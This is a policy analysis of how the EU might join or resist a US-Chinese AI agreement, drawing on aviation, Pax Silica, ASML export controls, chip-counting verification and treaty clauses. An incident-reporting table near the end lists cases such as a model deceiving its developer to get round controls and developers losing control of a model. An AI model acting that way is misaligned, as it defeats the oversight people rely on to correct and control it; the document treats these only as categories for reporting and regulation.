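In October 2016 ICAO adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). Airlines may emit as much as they like under the scheme, but they must pay for emission cuts elsewhere to offset growth above a baseline. Participation was voluntary until 2027. A month before the vote, the United States and China had jointly declared that they expected to be early participants. The United States took part from the start in 2021, but China did not.

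European countries joined from the start too, although the scheme was weaker than the EU's own. They then tried to stop it from replacing EU law. ICAO's convention allows a country to notify the agency that its rules differ from an international standard, and the EU's members did this in 2018 to protect their charge on flights within Europe. In 2019 the ICAO assembly declared that CORSIA should be the only global measure of its kind, to avoid a patchwork of national and regional charges. European governments recorded a reservation. They were arguing, in effect, that countries could go further than CORSIA, while many other countries wanted it to be the limit.

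The EU joined the global scheme but also kept a legal way to return to its own. A 2023 directive extended the exemption for most flights to and from other continents only until the end of 2026, and required the Commission to review CORSIA by July 2026. The Commission had to propose charging for departing flights from 2027 if ICAO had not strengthened CORSIA enough by the end of 2025, or if the participating countries accounted for less than 70% of emissions from international aviation.

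#### Planes and models

Every EU country had a seat in ICAO and helped to negotiate CORSIA, so it is weak evidence of whether the EU would accept rules that the United States and China had written without it. It does suggest that if a global text were weaker than EU law, the EU would probably accept the text, keep its own stricter rules where it could, and call the result a first step.

The AI Act should be easier to defend than the aviation charge. Other governments objected mainly to paying for emissions over their own territory or the open sea, while the Act regulates models that companies choose to sell in Europe. However, the Court had upheld the aviation charge too, and the EU still retreated, because China could hurt Airbus and European governments were not willing to accept that harm for a law they had all approved. If the United States and China agreed on AI rules and both disliked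 the Act's additional duties, they could again put pressure on European companies. The EU would need to know beforehand how much harm to those companies its governments would accept.

The notification to ICAO is perhaps the most useful part of the precedent because it shows that the EU can join a global scheme and state openly that its own rules differ, if the treaty allows this. If a US-Chinese text had no such procedure, the EU would have to choose between changing its law and staying out.

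### Pax Silica

The EU's most recent decision about an AI text that others had already signed concerned the *Pax Silica Declaration*. It is an imperfect precedent for rules written by the United States and China, because it came from one power and one of Pax Silica's aims is to make its members less dependent on China. The declaration is very general. Its signatories affirm a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and describe reliable supply chains as indispensable.

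The United States invited individual countries as well as the EU to join Pax Silica. Greece, Finland and Sweden signed before the EU did, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Their signing put pressure on the other member states. Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reports that Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly supported joining and wanted the EU to present a united front towards Washington.

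France was the most prominent sceptic. According to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), France called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe" and said it contradicted the EU's plans for technological sovereignty. Tao was writing for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which had its own reasons to highlight the quarrel, and took the phrase from Euronews without naming the official who used it. Ding Chun, who directs the Center for European Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times that Europe might have to buy more American technology and accept American restrictions on chips.

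France's requests in the negotiations were more modest. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that France and some other countries wanted to know what role the Council would have in steering EU participation, and how Pax Silica would fit with the G7's work. They also asked for a stronger reference to European unity, because some feared that Washington might try to divide the member states.

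The Commission answered in a statement to the Council, promising to keep governments informed and to ask for their guidance before Pax Silica meetings. It said taking part would not affect the EU's regulatory autonomy, its export controls or its screening of foreign investment. It had obtained explicit American commitments that Pax Silica would not duplicate or replace the G7's work.

The Commission had secured less on chips. It said it was joining on the understanding that a joint EU-US statement of August 2025 guaranteed Europe's access to advanced semiconductors. It said it would ask the United States to confirm this, but it recommended joining before it had the confirmation. The guarantee mattered because the EU intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips under its trade deal with Washington, as Newswav notes.

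The governments' ambassadors in Brussels approved the EU's entry on 3 June without discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). The Council was due to confirm the decision five days later. A senior Commission official then flew to the United States to sign, and spokesman Thomas Regnier stressed that the Commission had a mandate from the Council, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). The Court's ruling on non-binding texts had made such a mandate necessary. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented the signature as a contribution to technological sovereignty, although France had said that joining would undermine it.

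Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) describes the procedure as orderly but democratically invisible, because the Commission published no impact assessment and the European Parliament held no debate beforehand. The complaint is fair for a political commitment, but a binding treaty would almost certainly need Parliament's consent.

France's objections therefore shaped how the EU would take part, but apparently not what it signed. In its statement, the Commission tells European governments what it will do on their behalf, but the statement does not oblige Washington to do anything. That was probably enough for a declaration that creates no legal duties. If the EU joined a binding treaty on the same basis, a statement to its own Council would not protect the AI Act from a conflicting clause in the treaty.

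### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026 the United States asked its Pax Silica partners to sign a second declaration that treated economic security as part of national security. This time European governments objected to parts of the draft, which Euronews had seen. Key4biz, an Italian news site, describes their concerns in detail.

Several governments thought that "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" were too vague and asked for objective criteria. They worried that Washington could otherwise decide for itself what the terms covered, introduce new restrictions and expect its allies to follow. They had in mind the rules the Biden administration published in January 2025, which would have limited how many advanced AI chips some EU countries could buy, but not others. Such differences are awkward for the EU because goods are supposed to move freely between its members,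 so a chip sold in one country can end up in another. The Trump administration withdrew the rules before they took effect.

The wording on AI caused another dispute. According to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*, Trump had renamed AI "super intelligence" by executive order. The Commission proposed a note saying that, for the EU, the term meant artificial intelligence, because it wanted the declaration to be consistent with the AI Act, which does not use the term. Both sides may have meant the same thing, but a reader who took "super intelligence" in the stronger sense that MIRI uses could have thought that the declaration covered much less than the Act.

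Governments also feared that Washington would use a proposed working group on pro-innovation rules to put pressure on EU law, including the AI Act.

#### What the final text changed

The EU had little time to negotiate. Its governments authorised the Commission to discuss the text on Wednesday 11 November, and the ceremony took place in San Francisco the following Sunday.

The version that Tulsa Today reprints has a footnote saying that, for some participants, "super intelligence" refers to "artificial intelligence". This is close to what the Commission wanted, although it does not name the EU. The footnote was already in the text when the first ten countries signed, so the Commission could sign later without adding its own.

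The definitions are longer than the terms that worried European governments, but not much more precise. Sensitive technologies include software, materials and knowledge whose theft or transfer would give a hostile actor a meaningful military advantage or "undue economic leverage" over the participants. Two governments could easily disagree about what is undue. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy systems and digital platforms. The text refers to cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", which suggests that each participant keeps its own. But it still calls the protection of these technologies a shared endeavour, an idea that had troubled some governments when they saw it in the draft.

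The US State Department's announcement still proposes a working group on "pro-innovation policy frameworks", the first of five, although Europeans had objected to it.

#### Whether the EU signed

The EU did not sign the declaration in San Francisco because the Commission had not received the Council's authorisation in time, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times and Euronews. The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign later that week. But by early December, no announcement of an EU signature seems to have appeared, nor any note setting out the EU's own reading of the text. The Commission may still be waiting for authorisation, or it may have signed without attracting attention.

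The footnote shows that the United States will accommodate a European concern when it loses nothing by doing so. A similar footnote would work less well in a binding treaty on frontier AI, because each party could then apply the treaty to a different set of models.

China, the main rival that Pax Silica is meant to guard against, would also help write a US-Chinese text. Its foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by warning against closed and exclusive circles in AI, 观察者网 reports. European governments that accepted an American draft partly to stay close to Washington would not have the same reason to accept one from Beijing. But with a joint text, they might worry less about being drawn into the rivalry between the two countries.

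The EU now faces a smaller version of the choice it would have with a US-Chinese text. The declaration leaves its most important terms for the working groups to apply. If the EU signs, it could join their discussions of which technologies count as sensitive and what good AI regulation looks like, but it would give Washington another place to criticise the AI Act. If it stays out, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands may sign anyway, and American officials could then hold these discussions with three member states instead of with the Commission.

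## What Europe could offer or withhold

The United States and China would probably reopen a finished text for Europe only if it set limits on computing power. Inspectors would then have to count advanced chips, and the factories that make them depend on machines from one Dutch company. However, the Dutch government, rather than the EU, decides who may buy those machines. If the text only required tests and incident reports, the two governments would need little from Europe, which buys most of its AI models, chips and cloud services from American companies.

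### ASML and its suppliers

ASML, based in Veldhoven, makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which leading chipmakers need for their most advanced chips (International Business Times, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and print coarser patterns, though a factory can use them to print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times.

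In the third quarter of 2026 ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, along with 85 DUV machines. Taiwan accounted for 32% of its equipment sales, South Korea for 31%, China for 23% and the United States for 13%, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML expects demand to exceed what it can build in both 2027 and 2028.

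ASML depends in turn on other European companies. Germany's Zeiss makes the lenses and mirrors (UA.News, *Netherlands rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China*), and Trumpf, also German, makes lasers for the EUV machines. ASM International, another Dutch company, sells equipment that lays down very thin films on wafers.

China needs ASML too, but for older machines. The Dutch government has barred EUV sales to China since 2019 and restricted the best DUV machines in 2023. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, uses DUV machines to make AI processors for Huawei. Only about 40% of the chips on a wafer work when made this way, compared with the usual 80%.

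Europe would find it hard to use ASML's chipmaking machines as leverage. China wants to buy more of them and the United States wants ASML to sell China fewer, so an offer to one would be a loss to the other. A threat to stop deliveries to Taiwan and South Korea would not be very credible, because Europe buys the chips made there. Europe could more plausibly offer or withhold information.

### How equipment records could help to count chips

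A treaty that capped training would need some check on how many AI chips each side had. Neither drafter appears to have proposed using ASML's records for this, but it could work roughly as follows:

1. ASML gives inspectors a list of its machines, with the model, serial number and location of each. An EUV machine weighs well over 100 tonnes and needs ASML's engineers to install it, so a factory could hardly move one in secret.
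2. The inspectors work out the most that each factory could produce. Suppose a machine can make 100,000 exposures a month and each wafer needs 20. It can then finish at most 5,000 wafers. If a wafer holds 60 large AI chips and 80% of them work, the limit is 240,000 working chips a month.
3. The inspectors compare this limit with the factory's own records, which show how much of its capacity went to AI chips and how much to other products, such as phone processors.
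4. They compare the factory's output with what chip companies say they sold and with what data centres say they bought.
5. If chips are missing, the inspectors ask where they went. ASML's servicing records could help here, because a machine that wears out parts faster than expected may be printing more than the factory declared.

The method would count chips but would not show how they were used, so a limit on individual training runs would still require checks inside data centres. Its main advantage may be diplomatic. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China would not accept it as a party to a treaty. ASML could tell inspectors what machines Taiwan has without Taiwan signing anything, although inspectors would still need Taiwan's factories to cooperate in the third step.

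The method would work less well in China. SMIC's DUV machines can print ordinary chips as well as AI processors, and inspectors would have to guess how many of the chips work. According to Hindustan Times, Chinese toolmakers supply over a quarter of the chipmaking equipment sold in China, up from under a tenth in 2021. ASML has no records of those machines. Beijing would also have good reason to object, because Washington could use a list of Chinese factories' equipment to design its next export controls.

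### Who controls the records and the licences

The Commission could not promise ASML's sales and servicing records to Washington and Beijing unless the Dutch government agreed. ASML owns those records and has to protect its customers' secrets. The Dutch government learns a machine's buyer and destination when ASML applies for an export licence. An EU regulation lists goods with both civilian and military uses, but national authorities decide on each licence, and a member state may control further goods to protect public security.

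The Dutch government defends this power. In November 2026 its foreign ministry said that each state was responsible for its own national security policy and export controls, according to UA.News, citing Politico. The EU could try to take over licensing by changing its regulation, since trade policy is one of its exclusive powers, but national governments have long resisted this.

The leaders of France, the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden, Finland and Croatia moved slightly towards a common policy on 2 December, when they signed a declaration with the heads of eight companies, including ASML, at the Tech Creators Summit in Paris. They promised to keep control over how they regulate companies in their jurisdictions and to coordinate their approach to trade and export controls with their main partners, according to the text in the Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare. The declaration leaves export licensing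 to national governments.

### Customers and computing power

Europe's other assets are its customers and the computers on its territory. Speaking about AI in June, von der Leyen said that the EU and the United States together made up 70% of the world market, according to InfoCom. That figure includes the Americans' home market, so it is a poor measure of how much they need Europe. A rough indication is that Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned 29% of its 2024 revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026) reports that 70 to 80% of Europeans use American AI models, though this presumably counts only those who use AI.

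The EU could threaten to close its market to American companies. They would lose a lot of money, and the Commission can already fine a developer or recall its model. But European businesses would lose the models they use. The threat would also be weaker against China, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which Europeans can run on their own computers without paying the developer.

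Europe has only about 5% of the world's computing capacity, according to *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial* (González, 2026). Its 19 "AI factories" give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers. The seven planned gigafactories would be much larger, and in July the Commission invited bids for them with €10 billion of public money.

The founders of a treaty could ignore Europe's public computers for now, but probably not once the gigafactories were running. The Commission has described a gigafactory as having about 100,000 advanced AI chips. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, one gigafactory would take roughly three years to reach 10²⁸ operations, the training limit in the hypothetical text compared with the AI Act above. All seven together could reach it in under six months if their owners could link them efficiently.

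The United States and China might also be able to apply their rules to much of Europe's computing power without the EU's agreement. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of the large data centres there, and Washington could require them to obey a training limit wherever they operate. It could also attach conditions to the American chips that the gigafactories will need.

### What Europe buys from the other two

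Europe depends on other countries for frontier models and nearly everything else an AI company needs. The market research company Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70% of the European cloud market and European providers about 15%. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Huawei is its main Chinese competitor, and no European company sells a comparable chip in large numbers. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in known large AI clusters and China about 15%.

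Changing suppliers would be expensive. Karine Brunet, chief operating officer of the consulting company Capgemini, said that European cloud services can cost up to 40% more, according to Reuters' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* (2026).

The June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how quickly Washington could use this dependence. The Commission replied that such measures should not discriminate against partners, but it had nothing comparable to withdraw. In August the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned of a "kill switch" that would let whoever controls the best models or essential components coerce Europe by cutting off access. A Dutch refusal to license new EUV machines would work much more slowly, because chipmakers could keep using the ones they already had.

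At the Paris summit, von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had restricted access to the most advanced technology over the past year. She concluded that Europe should invest where dependence was riskiest, according to HotNews' *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*, which draws on the French news agency AFP. In the two cases she had cited days earlier, Washington cut off models that Europeans were already using, while Beijing had only proposed to control exports of model weights.

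The summit responded with plans to build more in Europe, including a centre for chip design and a large European cloud provider that could compete with American and Chinese ones, according to ABC Color's *Europa se fija 5 proyectos de acelerón tecnológico* (2026). Mistral and its shareholder ASML plan to develop the computing capacity together. These projects will take years, so they would not help the EU much if a US-Chinese text appeared soon.

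### Pressure on the Netherlands

Washington might not need to bargain with the EU for ASML's cooperation, because it could pressure the company or the Dutch government directly. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, recounts how it did this during Trump's first term. A Chinese customer had ordered an EUV machine that contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed and the machine was never shipped. ASML is also exposed in the United States, where its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, develops and makes light sources for its machines.

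The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make such pressure routine. It would require allies to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China, and would extend US controls to their companies if they did not. The Senate version gives Washington 150 days to act, with one possible delay of up to 90 days, while the House version gives it 240. In early December, Congress had not yet decided whether to attach the bill to the annual defence budget law.

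The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that he was working with the Commission, Germany and France to stop it. If it passes, he will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU (Global Times, citing Reuters, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). He also complained that the United States still lets some advanced AI chips go to China while asking its allies for tighter controls. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

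China can put pressure on the Netherlands as well. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers began to run short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order the next month. In April 2026 China's commerce ministry threatened to take "necessary measures" if the MATCH Act became law.

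These cases suggest that the Netherlands alone would struggle to withhold ASML's cooperation if both powers wanted it. But pressure has led the Dutch to seek help from Brussels, Berlin and Paris, and joint countermeasures would be harder for Washington to ignore. The MATCH Act could also damage records that inspectors would need. If ASML had to stop servicing machines in China, it would no longer know where they were or how much their owners used them. In the Hindustan Times article, a lithography specialist who writes as Lithos Graphein says a Chinese competitor would probably take over the machines and hire ASML's local staff.

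### If the EU stayed outside

If an agreement required only tests and incident reports and the EU stayed out, the United States and China would mainly lose reports from European hospitals, banks or power companies that noticed a model behaving dangerously. Their companies would also still face separate rules in Europe. The EU would lose more, because it would have no right to receive the two countries' warnings or vote on the tests.

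A limit on computing power would make Europe's absence from the agreement more damaging to the United States and China. The limit would not cover every European data centre, and inspectors would have to count chips without ASML's records unless Washington obtained them from The Hague. The two countries could respond by refusing to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. That would hurt Europe quickly, while the loss of Dutch cooperation would affect the United States and China only as their chip counts became less reliable.

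### If the EU joined

If it joined the agreement, the EU would have to accept limits on what companies did in its gigafactories, and probably inspections there. It might also have to give up some of its own rules, depending on the agreement's text. ASML would have to trust an international body with its customers' secrets. In return, the EU could ask for access to incident notices and test results, and for a say in how inspectors counted chips.

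If the EU joined, the United States and China would lose some control, because a third member with its own regulator could question their test results. They would also have to share sensitive information with a bloc of 27 governments, any of which might leak it. China might suspect that the Dutch would side with Washington in a dispute over the records, since American pressure has shaped Dutch export policy for years. The two governments might accept these drawbacks if they had to verify a limit on training, but they would be unlikely to do so for an agreement about tests.

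Europe would also have to agree on what to ask for. The Commission would presumably want to protect the AI Act, while the Dutch government might prefer to use ASML's records to win relief from the MATCH Act. The United States could offer the Dutch that relief without changing its agreement with China.

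## Clauses that could let the EU join

A right to keep stricter rules would do more than any other clause to make a US-Chinese text acceptable to the EU, because the EU could then keep almost all of the AI Act in force. The text would also have to let the EU join in its own name. Most of the other clauses the EU might ask for would make membership more useful but wouldn't determine whether it could join. The EU has not published a list of the clauses it wants, and neither the United States nor China seems to have said what it would accept, so we can only infer their reactions from their past actions.

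### Three ways to fit two sets of rules together

Two sets of rules are interoperable if a company can obey both at once, even if they differ. For example, a developer that must send California a report within 15 days and the EU another within 10 days can do both. Under mutual recognition, each authority accepts the other's test or certificate as meeting its own requirement, so the developer does the work once. If the rules are identical, both authorities run the same tests and apply the same pass mark.

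The EU could accept interoperable rules with little change to its law. Mutual recognition would require it to trust foreign testers, while identical rules would require it to rewrite the AI Act or persuade the United States and China, both larger AI powers, to copy the Act. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls a clash of jurisdictions the biggest obstacle to interoperable regulation. Its first example is the AI Act, which raises foreign companies' costs because it applies beyond Europe. American negotiators would probably object to the Act for the same reason.

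### A right to keep stricter rules

Under Article 22 of the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), nothing in the convention limits a party's freedom to "grant a wider measure of protection". The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a better precedent for such a clause because the United States and China both belong to it. The protocol allows parties to take stricter measures than it requires, and the European Community used this right to end most production of chlorofluorocarbons a year early.

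Such a clause would address the fear that Washington and Beijing could lower standards inside Europe, but the word "protection", which suits a human rights treaty, could be too narrow for a text about dangerous models. A developer could argue that the clause doesn't let the EU require a summary of training data, because publishing one protects nobody from the dangers the text covers. The EU would be safer with a right to impose additional or stricter requirements on any model sold in its market.

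Washington would probably resist more than Beijing, because American companies have more European customers to lose and the Trump administration has pressed the EU for almost two years to loosen its digital laws. Beijing might suspect that Europe would use safety as an excuse to keep Chinese models out. The drafters could reduce that worry by requiring any stricter rules to apply equally to every developer, as the AI Act's rules already do.

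### Joining as the EU

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is open only to states. The Council of Europe convention allows the EU to sign, so the EU could ratify it even if none of its member states did. A US-Chinese text would need a similar clause before the EU could promise anything about testing commercial models.

The text should also settle how the EU votes. The 1992 climate convention, which the United States and China both ratified, gives an organisation like the EU as many votes as it has member states that are parties. The organisation cannot vote if any of those states votes for itself. If the EU joined a US-Chinese text without its member states, this formula would give it no votes. The Council of Europe convention does not set the EU's number of votes. It leaves that to rules of procedure, which the parties must adopt by consensus within a year of the convention taking effect.

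If the United States and China had one vote each as founders, they would be unlikely to give the EU's member states 27, so a single EU vote is more realistic. They might also prefer to deal with European governments one at a time, which some of those governments feared the United States would do through Pax Silica.

The United States and China could also reasonably ask who would be responsible if the EU broke a commitment. The UN climate convention requires an organisation that joins to declare which subjects fall within its powers. Under a similar clause, the EU could declare itself responsible for testing commercial models and leave military computing to its member states.

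### Disconnection clauses

If the member states joined alongside the EU, they would owe one another duties under both EU law and the treaty. A disconnection clause requires them to apply EU law among themselves. Under Article 27(2) of the Council of Europe convention, parties that belong to the EU "shall, in their mutual relations, apply European Union rules" on matters the convention covers, without prejudice to the convention's purpose or to its full application with other parties. Countries outside the EU that are bound by the same EU rules may do the same.

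A disconnection clause addresses the legal objection that no outside body should decide disputes about EU law between EU members. In 2006 the Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for taking the United Kingdom, then a member, to a law-of-the-sea tribunal over a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield. The Court held that the dispute was partly about EU law and so belonged before its own judges. Under the clause, a German complaint about how France had tested a Mistral model would be handled within the EU.

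However, the clause would do little to protect the AI Act, because most major developers are American or Chinese. If the agreement banned stricter rules, the EU could perhaps still apply its own to Mistral but not to OpenAI or DeepSeek, so European companies would face the heaviest duties in their own market.

The founders might still object that EU members could agree on laxer rules among themselves, for instance for training runs in a shared gigafactory. The condition about the treaty's purpose is meant to prevent that.

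### Inspections by the AI Office

An agreement that limited AI training would bring inspectors into European data centres, whose owners would worry about their trade secrets. The EU could propose that its own AI Office inspect these sites while an international team checks the office's work, as Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency have done with nuclear material since the 1970s.

Suppose the AI Office certified that a gigafactory held 100,000 AI chips and listed the serial number and position of each. The international team could pick 150 entries at random and look for those chips. If 2% of the entries were false, the chance of picking only true ones would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, so a short visit would expose the problem about 95% of the time. The team would not need to see what the chips were computing. But checking the list would not reveal undeclared data centres, so the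 team would also need the right to visit other places.

The AI Office would first need new legal powers and more staff. China might also object, as the Soviet Union did to Euratom, that America's allies would be inspecting themselves. The United States would worry that if Europe could inspect its own sites first, China would ask for the same, and the international team would then have to start from China's own counts.

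### Recognition of model evaluations

The AI Act favours mutual recognition in principle. Under *Recital 127*, in its preamble, the Commission should pursue recognition agreements with other countries. *Article 39* allows testing bodies from a country that has an agreement with the EU to do the work of European ones if they meet the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. But both provisions concern the certification of high-risk systems. A general-purpose model needs no certificate, because its developer evaluates it and answers to the AI Office. The EU would therefore have to decide separately which foreign evaluations to accept.

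Recognition would mainly address European businesses' fear of getting new models late. Developers want it too. In its August 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California's law, which the governor signed the next month, does not treat signatories of the Code as compliant.

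The EU's past agreements suggest that recognition would take years. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the agreement did not work in practice until they revised it in 2017. It still covers only inspections, and each side makes its own decisions about which medicines to approve. An aviation safety agreement between the EU and China took effect in 2020. Five years later, the head of the EU's aviation safety agency said the agency would need another three to six years to approve the C919, a Chinese airliner.

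The US and Chinese governments might welcome EU recognition of their tests, which would save their developers money. The EU could well be the reluctant party, because a Chinese institute would be judging Chinese companies that its government wants to succeed, and an American institute would face similar pressure.

The EU could offer to recognise test results but have its AI Office use the scores and methods to decide whether the model was safe enough. The founders might refuse to share the methods, since a good set of test questions about pathogens is itself dangerous. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Canadian proposal for this problem, under which evaluators would state their aims and methods openly but withhold hazardous data and successful ways of bypassing a model's safeguards.

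### A common incident report

The Commission complained in November that it had learned of some AI accidents from the press. A common report would help with that and spare developers from describing one accident in several formats. A comparison by METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows that reporting deadlines already differ a good deal. The last column uses the 72-hour notice between governments from the hypothetical text compared with the AI Act above.

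| Event | EU Code of Practice | California | Hypothetical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No separate deadline | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights that injures nobody | 5 days | No report | 72 hours, if the founders count it as serious |
| A death after developers lose control of a model | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, without other harm | Not listed | 15 days | 72 hours, if the founders count it as serious |

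From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. All three states allow only 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

One form could serve all these authorities if developers sent a short first notice by the earliest deadline and added the details later. The Code already requires reporting in stages, with signatories updating the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved and sending a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Governments would not have to agree on which events were serious, because each could mark the events its own law covered.

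An encouraging precedent is the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The United States and China are parties, and Euratom joined as an organisation. Under the convention, reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, and the United States and China would probably insist on something similar for military models in an AI agreement.

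Intelligence agencies would be the most likely to object, because a notice that a model had broken into a network might reveal the weakness it used. Beijing might also fear that Washington would use Chinese notices to justify new export controls. A promise to use notices only for safety would reassure both governments, but could make it harder for the Commission to act on what it learned.

### A seat where the thresholds change

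A treaty that seemed harmless when the EU joined could become a problem after its first revision. A seat on the body that revises the thresholds would give the EU a say in those changes, which would partly answer Europeans who object to living under other people's rules.

Amendments to the Council of Europe convention take effect only after every party has accepted them. The same rule in an AI agreement would give the EU a veto, but it would be far too slow for updating a computing threshold. The Montreal Protocol lets its parties tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without a new round of ratifications. If they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide, as long as that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. An AI agreement could similarly require the support of both founders and of most later members.

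The United States and China would give up little under such a rule because each would keep a veto, but they could no longer quickly settle a threshold between themselves. They might instead offer the EU an advisory seat on a technical panel. That seat would be worth having if the text set minimum standards that the EU could exceed, but if the text set maximum standards, the seat would not protect the EU from a change it opposed.

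### Reservations and declarations

If the founders refused to reopen their text, the EU could try to attach a reservation or an interpretative declaration when it joined. A reservation changes what the treaty requires of the party that makes it, while an interpretative declaration only explains how that party understands a provision. Whether a statement counts as one or the other depends on its content, whatever the party calls it.

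Switzerland attached what it called an interpretative declaration to the European Convention on Human Rights, narrowing the right to a fair trial. Marlène Belilos challenged the declaration after a police board in Lausanne fined her over a demonstration. In 1988, the European Court of Human Rights treated it as a reservation, found it invalid, and held Switzerland to the full obligation.

If the US-Chinese text did not mention stricter rules, the EU could declare when joining that it understood the text to allow them. The United States and China might disagree, but the EU's position would be defensible. If the text banned stricter rules, the same declaration would be a reservation, meaning an attempt to exempt the EU from the ban. That would not be allowed if the text prohibited reservations, or if the ban was so central that an exception would defeat the treaty's purpose.

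The Council of Europe convention forbids all reservations except one, for federal states whose regions have law-making powers. The EU is not a state, so it could not use that exception. Instead, it prepared two declarations that the convention allows, covering private companies and the territory where the convention applies. The Council of the EU published them with the text. A US-Chinese text could also invite each party to declare how it would carry out its duties, which the founders might accept more easily than an open right to make reservations.

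### The state of the technical work

Mutual recognition and common reports both depend on people measuring the same things in the same way, and work to standardize these measurements is at an early stage.

American, Chinese and European standards bodies already work together in the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI. A company can comply with it without showing that a particular model is safe. Europe's own standards for high-risk systems are late. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, cites the delay as one reason companies face a greater compliance burden.

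Government institutes have made more progress on testing models. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They still belong to it, but China is not a member. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and now concentrates on measurement.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It covers tests graded by software, often with another AI model, and recommends checking a sample of the grades against human judgement. It does not cover adversarial testing, AI agents, a model's tendency to misbehave, or how much a model helps someone carry out a task such as making a weapon. It also omits guidance on interpreting results,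 which a treaty would need if it required models to pass a test.

Agents caused the accidents of summer 2026, so this is a serious gap. AISI says the members plan to work on agents next. The network's third joint testing exercise already covered agents, and the Commission took part. AISI does not list the United States among the participants. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), remains in the network, but its parent agency, NIST (2026), says it will "advocate for U.S. interests" there as well as for sound measurement.

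Comparisons of the laws are more encouraging. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, examines nine frameworks, including the EU's Code, six state bills and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce risks. They differ in which models and dangers they cover, and the EU covers more of both than any current state law. CSIS finds that many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups influenced the texts on both sides of the Atlantic, and does not attribute the similarity to the Brussels effect.

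Similar duties can still produce evidence that another regulator cannot use. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. But METR points out that the auditor checks whether a company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. Such an audit would tell the AI Office little about a new model. Neither comparison includes Chinese rules, so they don't show how closely a text acceptable to Beijing would match the Code.

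### One model with and without recognition

Suppose an American company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. This is below the 10²⁶ threshold in the hypothetical text, but the US-Chinese committee lists the model anyway because it is unusually good at hacking. CAISI spends 30 business days testing the model for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The model passes, and the company wants to sell it in Europe. The text sets only minimum requirements, so the EU could still apply stricter ones.

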